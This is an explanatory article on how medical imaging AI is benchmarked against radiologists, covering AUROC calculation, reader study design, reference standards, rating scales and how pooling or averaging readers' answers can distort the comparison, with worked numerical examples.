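# Comparing imaging AI with radiologists: the limits of expert readings as a baseline

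## How imaging AI is compared with radiologists

Imaging AI is software that uses a medical image, such as an X-ray, CT scan or mammogram, to estimate whether a patient has a given disease. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in interpreting these images, so researchers usually compare the software with them. Many studies report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for each, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation of sick from healthy patients. In PANORAMA, a large study of pancreatic cancer on CT published as *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), the AI reached 0.92 and the pool of 68 radiologists reached 0.88.

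Researchers can compute the AI's AUROC with little work by running the software on the test images and using its scores. They need an experiment to get the radiologists' AUROC, because radiologists' ordinary work produces almost none of the data needed to calculate it.

### What radiologists and models produce

A radiologist normally writes a report to the doctor who requested the scan. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests that the report include relevant clinical information, the findings, a comparison with earlier scans where these exist, and an "impression". The impression gives a specific diagnosis if possible, or a list of candidate diagnoses if not, along with any further tests that would help.

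Radiologists often express doubt in the wording of their reports. In a sample chest X-ray report in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), a cloudy area in the right lower lung "may represent pneumonia", and the spine shows "possibly" mild degenerative changes. McCoubrie writes in *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) that most if not all scans leave some uncertainty. Standardised vocabularies for expressing it are not widely used, and formal grading systems cover only some kinds of case, so McCoubrie prefers free text. McCoubrie also cites a figure that radiologists recommend an additional test up to 30% of the time. Recommending an MRI when unsure can be good medicine, but it is not obvious how to score that recommendation as right or wrong.

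Researchers cannot easily convert the wording of radiology reports into numbers afterwards. Earlier attempts asked experts to assign probabilities to phrases such as "possible", but *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) calls that approach unreliable because the experts were inconsistent. The degree of certainty also depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty.

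An image classifier, by contrast, outputs a number for every finding it covers. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually works for chest X-rays. The network computes a raw score for each finding and passes each one separately through a sigmoid function, which converts it to a number between 0 and 1. One X-ray might get 0.83 for fluid around the lung and 0.12 for a fracture. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because a patient can have both conditions or neither. They look like probabilities, but the AUROC uses only their order.

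### From scores to an AUROC

To get a decision out of a score, someone has to pick a threshold and call every case at or above it positive. Two proportions then describe how well the decisions match the truth:

- Sensitivity = diseased cases called positive ÷ all diseased cases
- Specificity = healthy cases called negative ÷ all healthy cases

Each threshold gives one pair of values for sensitivity and specificity, called an operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also produces more false positives, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) across all thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under that curve.

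A radiologist who answers only yes or no also applies a threshold, but it is unstated, and the study records a single operating point. These points vary widely between radiologists. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), eight radiologists read the same 300 cases, with sensitivity ranging from 0.564 to 0.782 and specificity from 0.764 to 0.917. Some of that spread may come from skill and some from caution, since a radiologist who calls more cases positive moves along the same ROC curve without getting any better or worse at telling cancers from benign lumps. The two ranges alone do not show how much each contributes.

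The AUROC removes the need to choose a threshold for the comparison. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained it to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is the average over all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, where a pair counts 1 if the diseased case scores higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

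If three diseased cases have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy cases have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, pairing each diseased case with each healthy one gives twelve pairs.

| | Healthy 0.7 | Healthy 0.4 | Healthy 0.2 | Healthy 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Diseased 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Diseased 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The sum is 9½, and 9½ ÷ 12 = 0.792.

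Calculating the area under the curve also gives 0.792. A threshold of 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 2/3 at a false-positive rate of 1/4, and lowering it to 0.4 gives a sensitivity of 1 at a false-positive rate of 1/2. When all such points are plotted and joined with straight lines, the area has three parts. Up to a false-positive rate of 1/4, the curve is flat at a height of 1/3, which contributes 0.083. From 1/4 to 1/2, it slopes up from 2/3 to 1 because of the tie, which contributes 0.208. After that it stays at 1, which contributes 0.5.

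The same arithmetic works on a radiologist's answers if they are graded. Hanley and McNeil used one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans from patients with neurological problems, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting over all 2,958 abnormal-normal pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893. Fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gave 0.911, using the binormal model, which assumes that the reader's suspicion follows a normal distribution in each group. The results differ because a five-step scale produces many ties. The two methods nearly agree when the score is finely graded, as a typical model's output is.

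The AUROC does not show how a model performs at a particular threshold. Halving all of a model's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but can change the decisions made at a fixed threshold. Two tests can also have the same AUROC even though their ROC curves cross. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a guide for radiologists, shows two such tests, one better when false alarms must be few and the other better when missing a disease is the greater danger.

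### Anatomy of a reader study

Researchers run reader studies to get graded answers from radiologists. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a reader study as one in which readers interpret images for a specified task and give an objective interpretation, such as a rating of how likely a condition is. When several readers read many cases, the design is called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC). *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviews 51 MRMC studies and shows how researchers ran them in the early 2010s.

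Most studies draw their cases from past scans. When a disease is rare, a random sample would include very few patients who have it, so researchers build an enriched set with a far higher share of diseased patients than a clinic sees. In PANORAMA's reader study, 144 of 391 patients (37%) had pancreatic cancer. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used all 129 eligible malignant lesions and 129 randomly chosen benign ones. Enrichment need not change sensitivity, specificity or AUROC if researchers select only on disease status, because their formulas don't depend on the share of patients with the disease. Deliberately selecting difficult cases can change these measures, and 11 of the 51 studies reviewed by Dendumrongsup and colleagues had done this.

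A comparison needs a fixed reference standard, the procedure used to decide whether each patient counts as having the disease. It may be a biopsy, a period of follow-up, another scan or a panel of doctors. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes one common choice, a group of independent expert clinicians separate from the readers. Among the 51 reviewed studies, 25 combined several sources, 14 relied on imaging alone and only 5 relied on tissue alone.

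The median study in the review had six readers. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes it as uncontroversial good practice to use radiologists typical of those who would do the work in a clinic, to withhold from them which patients have the disease and how common it is in the set, and to show them the cases in random order. Practice varies on whether readers are told how common the disease is. In the breast ultrasound study with 129 lesions of each kind, readers were told about the even split, on the grounds that undisclosed enrichment can distort their thresholds.

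The readers also need a form to fill in, which may offer a few categories or a percentage scale, and this choice can affect the results. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compared language models that accept images with three radiologists in mammography. The radiologists received the same short guide to grading breast findings as the models, and an electronic form that matched the models' output template. This makes the answers comparable, but it asks the radiologists for something other than their usual report. In 37 of the 51 reviewed studies, the readers also had no clinical information about the patients.

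Researchers then compare the AI's scores and the readers' answers with the same reference standard, on the same cases. They calculate one AUROC for the AI. For the readers, they either average the individual AUROCs or calculate a joint one from pooled answers. If the readers answered only yes or no, the researchers have to use sensitivity and specificity instead, as in the mammography study.

The AUROC gap is the AI's AUROC minus the radiologists', so in PANORAMA it is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. The AI passed both tests set in advance in the protocol, first that its AUROC was no more than 0.05 below the radiologists' and then that it was higher than theirs.

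Regulators mostly want reader studies to measure how AI software changes radiologists' performance. In a typical MRMC study of an AI product, as Petrick and colleagues describe it, radiologists read the cases once without the software and once with it, and the result is the difference between the two readings. Petrick and colleagues concede that the readers often have less information than in a clinic and see a higher proportion of cases with disease. They find this often acceptable because the aim is to isolate the effect of the software, not to measure the "absolute" performance of clinicians in the real world. The same conditions affect both readings, so their effects largely cancel. They no longer cancel when researchers compare the unaided readings with the AI's own AUROC. For example, a missing patient history may make a radiologist less accurate but does not affect a model that never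 uses one.

### Comparator and reference standard

In studies of imaging AI, radiologists can be the comparator, meaning the people whose performance is compared with the AI's, and can also provide the reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct.

PANORAMA compared AI with the 68 radiologists. It used tissue examination and at least three years of clinical follow-up to determine who had cancer, so it could detect an error even if all 68 radiologists made it. Fytas and colleagues used radiologists only to set the reference standard. Two consultants labelled 650 chest X-rays from the images alone, a senior colleague settled their disagreements, and the researchers scored a range of models against the resulting labels. When the researchers replaced these labels with ones that the same two consultants had derived from the written reports, the models' AUROCs and ranking changed.

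In *MURA*, a well-known early study, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) released a collection of X-rays of the arm, from shoulder to finger, and trained a model to tell normal from abnormal. Six Stanford radiologists each labelled all 207 examinations in the test set as normal or abnormal, without any clinical information. The researchers drew three of the six at random, took their majority vote as the truth, and compared the model with the other three.

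The model's AUROC was 0.929, and at a threshold of 0.5 it had a sensitivity of 0.815 and a specificity of 0.887. The three radiologists had no AUROC because they answered only normal or abnormal. Each appears on the ROC plot as a single point above the model's curve, and Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that the model detected abnormalities less well than the radiologists did. They also computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, between each participant and the majority vote. The radiologists scored 0.731, 0.763 and 0.778, and the model scored 0.705.

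All these figures measure agreement with a panel of three other radiologists. On finger X-rays, the radiologists compared with the model reached a kappa of only 0.304 to 0.410, so they and the panel often disagreed. The model's 0.389 lies inside that range, but this is weak evidence of how many broken fingers it would find. The panel can be wrong, and its errors affect the scores of both the model and the radiologists compared with it.

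MURA did at least keep the radiologists being tested separate from those who set the reference answers. If a tested radiologist also voted on a panel of three, their vote would decide the answer whenever the other two disagreed, and they would automatically be marked correct. An AI never gets this advantage. Where radiologists are few, researchers can rotate the roles. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) did this in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, with five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays. They scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other four, so no one's own reading counted towards the answers used to score them. The drawback is that each radiologist is scored against a slightly different set of answers.

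The radiologists' figure can go up or down at each of these steps:

- the form of the answer, from yes or no to a percentage
- the method that turns a few answers into a curve
- the screen, image files and viewing software
- the patient history and earlier scans that readers do or do not get
- the setting, a test session or a working clinic
- the reference standard, above all when it consists of other radiologists
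- the choice and number of readers and cases

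## Asking radiologists for probabilities

To draw an ROC curve for radiologists, researchers need scores that rank patients by how suspicious their images look. Some researchers use the grades that clinics already use, and others create a confidence scale for the study, with five to a hundred steps.

### Clinical grades and study scales

BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) is the best-known clinical scale, and radiologists use it routinely for breast images. Category 1 means negative, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of malignancy. Category 4 is subdivided into 4a, 4b and 4c, and category 0 means the patient needs more imaging. Radiologists grade prostate MRI similarly with PI-RADS.

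Radiologists already give these grades in their normal reports, so researchers can use them without asking for anything new. In *Multi-modal artificial intelligence for the combination of automated 3D breast ultrasound*, two radiologists graded mammograms and two others graded ultrasound scans from the same 152 cases, 42 of them malignant. The researchers turned the grades into operating points to compare with the AI. A scale with k grades gives at most k − 1 operating points between the corners of the ROC plot, so the seven grades from 1 to 5 give up to six.

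However, the grades are not strictly in order of suspicion. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, by Mallett and colleagues, points out that categories 1 and 2 are both confident statements that there is no cancer. Category 1 means the radiologist saw nothing, and category 2 means they saw something harmless. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of cancers and grades them 1, and gives 60% of healthy women a 1 and the other 40% a 2. If the researchers treat 2 as more suspicious than 1, the missed cancers rank below the healthy women graded 2 and tie with the rest, which adds 0.1 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.03 to the AUROC. If they merge the two categories, the missed cancers tie with all the healthy women, which adds 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. The choice of coding changes the radiologist's AUROC by 0.02, which is half of the AI's lead in PANORAMA.

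Researchers have handled this in different ways. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) describes a study of 4,945 screening mammograms in which normal and benign readings were both scored zero. Category 0 has no obvious place on the scale from 1 to 5. One team in the review by Dendumrongsup and colleagues wrote that recoding categories 1 and 2 and dropping category 0 would have left too few cases for a usable ROC curve.

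Most other scales are used only in studies and test sets. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes an Australian set of 60 mammograms on which radiologists rate their confidence from 1 (completely confident the case is normal) to 5 (completely confident it is malignant). In *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs*, readers scored suspicious findings on chest X-rays from 1 to 100, and the highest score on an X-ray was the patient's score. Of the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, 25 used up to ten categories, 25 used longer or continuous scales, and one did not specify its scale.

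Radiologists rarely get practice with these scales. Only six of the 51 studies stated that the readers had trained on the scale beforehand. In nine studies, readers used different scales depending on what they thought they had found. Only three studies described how the scores were distributed, so the papers usually don't show whether the radiologists used the whole scale or only its two ends.

### A probability slider for chest X-rays

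In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to give probabilities on a slider. The cases were 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system, none of whom had an earlier chest X-ray. They mainly wanted to learn how radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own judgement, but the experiment also compares the AI with the radiologists directly.

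Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers varied two further pieces of information, which gives four conditions:

| | Without AI prediction | With AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| With clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes were a few lines long and others contained only the word "Trauma". The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition from the image alone.

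Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required a very large sample. The researchers therefore had each radiologist work under all four conditions, in one of three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and never saw a patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under every condition, in four sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget the earlier readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

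For each condition a patient might have, the radiologist moved a continuous slider to the probability that it was present. Six labels, taken from the language of radiology reports, divided the slider:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0 to under 10% |
| Very unlikely | 10 to under 30% |
| Unlikely | 30 to under 50% |
| Possible | 50 to under 70% |
| Likely | 70 to under 90% |
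| Highly likely | 90 to 100% |

Verbal labels on a probability scale help radiologists who rarely give percentages, but they can also influence the answer. If the scale puts 30% under "unlikely", a radiologist who would write "possible pneumonia" at that probability has to choose between the word and the number.

The form listed eight broad findings, with more specific ones below them. Radiologists had to score the specific findings only if they had given the broad one a probability above 10%. This saved time but left many specific findings without a score of their own. The main analysis avoids this problem by using two broad findings for which the AI also made predictions: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

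For each finding they had not ruled out, the radiologists also answered yes or no to whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers acknowledged in the instructions that one doctor does not usually do both jobs. From the probabilities and the yes-or-no answers, the researchers could estimate how cautious each radiologist was. In their model, a radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds of disease, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed c, which is how bad that radiologist considers a false positive relative to a false negative. Equivalently, p must exceed c ÷ (1 + c).

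For the two main findings, the median estimate of c was 0.489, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 33%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.271 to 1.263, or from 21% to 56%. Two radiologists who both put the slider at 40% could therefore easily make opposite recommendations. In a study that recorded only yes-or-no answers, they would seem to disagree about the X-ray.

Five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading all 324 patient cases with the history and the same slider. The researchers averaged the five probabilities and counted the finding as present if the average exceeded 50%. The result can differ from a majority vote. If the five gave 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the average is 52% and the finding counts as present, although three radiologists thought it unlikely. All the accuracy figures in the experiment measure agreement with this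 panel.

### What the slider experiment found

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each radiologist, and these figures are noisy because each depends on few positive cases. A radiologist in the first design gave 120 answers on the two main findings, but the panel found the condition in roughly 15% of cases, so only about 18 of those answers would be for positive cases. The researchers reduced the noise by pulling each radiologist's figure towards the group average. Three radiologists still ended up below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and the researchers attribute this to the small samples.

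The 78% figure also depends on the reference standard. When the researchers replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. The new standards agreed with the old one in about 89% of cases. Across the other subsets and definitions they tried, the share of radiologists the AI beat ranged from 61% to 88%.

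To measure the effect of history and AI help, the researchers used the deviation from the panel standard:

Deviation = |p − ω|

Here p is the radiologist's probability, and ω is 1 if the panel counted the finding as present and 0 if not. A radiologist who gives 30% to a patient without the finding has a deviation of 0.3. With the X-ray alone, the average deviation was 0.226. Adding the patient's history lowered it by 0.009, or 4.0%.

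AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the radiologists' estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI gave a finding a low probability and hurt when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

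The AUROC depends only on how a radiologist ranks the patients, so a radiologist who gives every healthy patient 30% instead of 10% has a larger deviation but the same AUROC, provided the ranking stays the same. The 4.0% is therefore not a gain in AUROC, and it can't be used to work out how far history would have narrowed the gap with the AI.

To check whether their results came from the way radiologists used the slider, the researchers recalibrated the answers. For example, if cases a radiologist scored at 60% were positive only 40% of the time, those answers became 40%. The pattern of help and harm from the AI remained, but the average benefit of patient history shrank from 0.009 to 0.002, with a standard error of 0.003, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. History may have changed how high radiologists set the slider more than how they ranked the patients, although recalibration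 can also shrink a real effect by moving the scores closer together.

In a second check, they treated the slider as six categories and replaced each answer with the midpoint of its labelled interval, so 62% became 60%. The pattern of AI effects again stayed the same.

The last check was whether effort affected accuracy. The researchers offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win a $120 bonus, and that chance rose as their mean squared error fell. This rule rewards honest probabilities. If a radiologist believes the probability is 30% and reports 30%, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if they report 50% and to 0.30 if they report 0%. The bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.95). The instructions described the target as the average answer of an independent group of radiologists, so the bonus rewarded agreement with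 other radiologists.

These checks concern the effects of history and AI help, not the ranking of the AI against the radiologists. Recalibration could hardly have changed that ranking, because an adjustment that keeps a radiologist's answers for a finding in the same order leaves the AUROC for that finding unchanged.

Some evidence also suggests that the slider did not make the radiologists worse. The researchers used software to extract yes-or-no findings from the reports that Stanford's radiologists had originally written on these patients, and converted the slider answers to yes or no at a 50% cutoff. Both groups of radiologists disagreed with the panel in 19.4% of cases. The slider readings are now public in the Collab-CXR dataset, which covers 104 chest conditions.

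### When most patients score zero

In the slider experiment, the radiologists had to give a probability for each broad finding, including the ones they thought absent. Mallett and colleagues describe what can happen when radiologists score only what they find. Ten radiologists read CT scans of the colon (CT colonography) from 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The radiologists read each scan once with software that marks possible polyps and once without.

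The researchers asked radiologists for a confidence score from 1 to 100 for each possible polyp. Radiologists were to give 25 or more to polyps they were confident about, and 1 to 24 to irregularities that were probably something else. They rarely gave scores below 25. A normal colon contains too many small irregularities to score, and a radiologist who thought something was a polyp tended to be confident about it. Patients in whom the radiologist reported nothing had no score, so the statistician gave them a zero.

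Zero was the most common score for each of the five readers whose results the paper shows in detail. Their other scores formed a second peak at higher values. Mallett and colleagues compare this to rainfall data, where many days have no rain and the others have varying amounts.

They then calculated the AUROC in three ways from the same scores, for readings without the software:

| Reader | Counting pairs | Binormal curve | "Proper" binormal curve |
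|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 4 | not calculable | not calculable | 1 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

The "proper" version of the binormal model rules out curves with an implausible hook below the diagonal. For reader 2, the choice of method changes the AUROC by 0.215, and reader 5 is either worse than guessing or clearly better, depending on the method. The researchers chose these five readers because they illustrate the problems best, so the effect may be smaller for the average reader. But the typical difference between two imaging tests in published studies is around 0.07, which is smaller than the difference between methods for readers 1, 2, 3 and 5.

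The ties at zero explain most of the discrepancy. For example, a radiologist might find polyps in half of the patients who have them and raise no false alarms. The patients with detected polyps then rank above every healthy patient, and those with missed polyps tie with every healthy patient at zero. Counting pairs, with each tie worth half, gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A fitted binormal curve can give a much higher value, because the binormal model assumes that suspicion varies smoothly among the patients rated zero and that those with missed polyps would still tend to rank higher, although the radiologist gave no information about how these patients differ.

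Halligan and colleagues use the same study to argue that several requirements of ROC analysis had failed:

- The scores did not follow a normal distribution, and no rescaling could make them do so, because it would leave all the zeros tied.
- The observed points lay in the lower left of the plot, so most of the area came from a part of the curve without data. Only 15% to 47% of the patients, depending on the reader, shaped the curve at all.
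- Some readers had so few false positives that standard software could not fit a curve. This happened for half of them.
- A zero referred to the whole colon, whereas a score of 70 referred to one spot in it.

The median reader had only two false positives in readings without the software, so the scores of one or two patients can determine the result. When reader 4 used the software, the two false positives had scores of 40 and 50, and the fitted curve had an AUROC of 0.84. Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70 as an experiment, and the AUROC rose to 0.96. Raising the scores of two healthy patients can only lower an AUROC calculated by counting pairs, or leave it unchanged, so the rise came entirely from the curve fitting.

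The meaning of the scores was also uncertain. Halligan and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists gave ten different explanations of "high confidence", including that the image was good, the finding was obvious and the finding was familiar. In the colonography study, radiologists gave higher scores to larger polyps. A radiologist can be just as sure of a small polyp as of a large one, so the scores may partly have measured size.

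Whether the software appeared to help also depended on the measure. With it, readers 2, 3 and 4 gained 21, 22 and 13 percentage points of sensitivity and lost 15, 11 and 4 points of specificity, and their AUROCs fell. Reader 1 found no more patients with polyps than without the software, but gained 4 points of specificity and had one of the largest increases in AUROC.

Defenders of the AUROC reply that readers who report more polyps and also raise more false alarms have only lowered their threshold. Mallett and colleagues answer that a microscope also changes the threshold at which someone can detect abnormal cells, yet nobody considers it irrelevant for that reason. Their answer is convincing for polyps the radiologist had not seen, since lowering a threshold doesn't reveal an overlooked polyp, but it is weaker for polyps the radiologist had seen and dismissed. Nobody can tell these two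 kinds of polyp apart from the published scores, because both were recorded as zeros.

Halligan and colleagues prefer sensitivity and specificity at the threshold used in clinics, combined into a "net benefit" that also accounts for how common the disease is and how harmful each kind of error would be. They still consider the AUROC useful early in a test's assessment, before its clinical use is settled.

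### Yes-or-no answers compared with ratings

The colonography results might suggest that radiologists perform differently when they use an unfamiliar scale. Gur, Bandos and colleagues tested this with mammograms in *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists rated 155 examinations both by deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests, as in a screening clinic, and by giving a score from 0 to 100.

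Each radiologist's recall decisions gave one operating point, and their scores gave an ROC curve. The researchers measured the vertical distance between the point and the curve, which is the difference in sensitivity at the same specificity. Four radiologists did better with the scores, four did better with the yes-or-no decision, and one had a point on the curve. The differences ranged from −0.046 to 0.128, and only one was statistically significant. The average was 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.063).

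Neither format had a systematic advantage across these nine radiologists. The result is less certain for individuals, because the confidence interval for a single reader was about 0.2 wide on average, so a difference of several percentage points in sensitivity could go undetected. More importantly, the comparison covers only the specificity each radiologist actually chose. It shows that the curve passes close to the right point there, but provides little evidence about the rest of the curve, which caused the trouble in the colonography study.

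In *Rating scales for observer performance studies* (Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz, 2010), eight radiologists read 300 screening mammograms, 66 of them with cancer, and gave each both a BI-RADS category and a confidence rating on a nine-point scale. The two scales gave similar AUROCs, but the confidence intervals were substantially narrower for the nine-point scale. The radiologists used BI-RADS as they would in a clinic, and their use of it varied. Two used only categories 0, 1 and 2, three used the full scale, and three used categories 3 to 5 sparingly.

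Both experiments used mammograms, which can look more or less suspicious, but other detection tasks are closer to yes or no. *Binary and non-binary detection tasks* reports on readers who scored four abnormalities on a percentage scale. The researchers had trained the readers to spread their ratings over a wide range, yet an extremely large share of the scores for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and rib fractures lay above 89% or below 11%. Scores were less extreme for lung nodules and for interstitial disease, which affects the tissue between the air sacs.

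More training probably wouldn't help. Halligan and colleagues object that doctors in a clinic usually make yes-or-no decisions, and they quote Gur's view that a spread of ratings may reflect how subtle an abnormality looks rather than how sure the reader is of having seen it. For a clear-cut finding such as a pneumothorax, a 0 to 100 scale may record little more than a yes or no. Researchers then face much the same problem as when they estimate an AUROC from a single yes-or-no point.

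### Calibration, ranking and pooled scores

Even when scores are well spread, few radiologists will use percentages in exactly the same way. A radiologist is well calibrated if 30% of the patients they score at 30% have the disease, 60% of those they score at 60%, and so on. In the slider experiment, the average answer on the two main findings was 23%, but the panel judged these findings present only about 15% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the panel's cut-off, since a patient with an average panel score of 45% counts as healthy.

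Poor calibration does not affect the AUROC of a single radiologist, because only the order of the scores counts. Suppose that two radiologists read the same six patients, three with a disease and three without:

| Patient | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Diseased 2 | 35% | 85% |
| Diseased 3 | 15% | 65% |
| Healthy 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Healthy 2 | 10% | 60% |
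| Healthy 3 | 5% | 40% |

Both put the patients in the same order and make one mistake, ranking the third diseased patient below the first healthy one. Each gets 8 of the 9 pairs right, an AUROC of 0.889. At a threshold of 50%, however, A finds one of the three diseased patients with no false alarms, while B finds all three with two false alarms.

The trouble starts when researchers put all the scores into one list and calculate a single AUROC. The list has six scores from diseased patients and six from healthy ones, which makes 36 pairs:

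| Diseased patient scored by | Healthy patient scored by | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8 of 9 |
| B | B | 8 of 9 |
| B | A | 9 of 9 |
| A | B | 1 of 9 |

The total is 26 of 36, an AUROC of 0.722. Nearly all of the loss comes from the last row, which compares A's modest scores for diseased patients with B's high scores for healthy ones, comparisons that no radiologist made.

An AI with an AUROC of 0.80 on the same patients would be 0.089 below the average of the two radiologists but 0.078 above their pooled AUROC. Pooling doesn't lower the AI's AUROC because all its scores come from one source, so the AI can appear better than two radiologists who each rank the patients better than it does.

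The problem grows with the number of radiologists. If R radiologists all read the same patients, only one pair in R compares two scores from the same radiologist. That is half of the pairs with two radiologists and a tenth with ten.

Pooling can also make radiologists look better than they are if they read different patients. Suppose B, who gives high scores, reads mostly diseased patients, and A, who gives low scores, reads mostly healthy ones. In most pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient, the diseased patient then has the higher score, even if neither radiologist can tell the patients apart.

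Researchers can avoid both errors by calculating an AUROC for each radiologist and averaging the results, if each has read enough diseased and healthy patients. Recalibrating each reader's scores before pooling also reduces the problem, but it requires enough cases per reader to estimate how that person uses the scale.

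## Building a human ROC curve from yes-or-no decisions

Many studies don't collect graded answers, so the researchers have only one operating point per reader to compare with the AI's whole curve. They can leave the readers as points on the plot, as in MURA, average the points, or turn them into an AUROC. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI reported simple averages of sensitivity, specificity or figures derived from them. The choice of method can change the AUROC calculated from the same radiologists' readings by 0.08 or more.

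### One reader, three AUROCs

Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.80, which gives one point on the ROC plot. The simplest way to get an AUROC is to join that point to the lower-left and upper-right corners with straight lines. The area under those lines equals the AUROC calculated by counting pairs.

In 64% of pairs (0.80 × 0.80), the radiologist calls the diseased patient positive and the healthy one negative. In another 32%, both patients get the same answer, and these ties count half. The total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. For any single point, the sum simplifies to:

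AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

As in the colonography study, the ties keep this figure low, and the binormal model breaks them by assumption. Its equal-variance version gives the radiologist's suspicion the same spread in both groups, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity) = 0.8416 + 0.8416 = 1.683

AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2) = Φ(1.190) = 0.883

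Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The √2 comes from comparing two patients at a time, because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score alone.

If the same radiologist uses a four-category form with boundaries at false-positive rates of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, the model gives sensitivities of 0.515, 0.800 and 0.954. Joining those three points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.863.

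| Answer and method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, straight lines | 0.800 |
| Four categories, straight lines | 0.863 |
| Smooth binormal curve | 0.883 |

An AI with exactly this radiologist's ability and a finely graded score would have an AUC of 0.883. It would appear to outperform the radiologist by 0.083 if compared with the AUC of 0.800 calculated from the yes-or-no decisions.

The binormal figure is still a guess. If the true curve bows outward everywhere, as a sensible reader's should, one yes-or-no point with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 is compatible with any AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92. The lower limit is the straight-line figure. The upper limit is the area under a single straight line that starts on the left edge at a sensitivity of 0.60, passes through the point, and reaches the top at a false-positive rate of 0.40.

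### Why the average reader looks worse than the readers

When a study has several readers, researchers often average their sensitivities and specificities and plot the result as "the average radiologist". Three readers could all have the ability described above but differ in how readily they call a case positive. The last column of the table describes an AI with an AUROC of 0.85, which is worse than all three readers.

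| | False-positive rate | Reader's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.429 |
| Middle reader | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.734 |
| Lenient reader | 0.50 | 0.954 | 0.929 |
| Average of the three | 0.25 | 0.756 | 0.786 |
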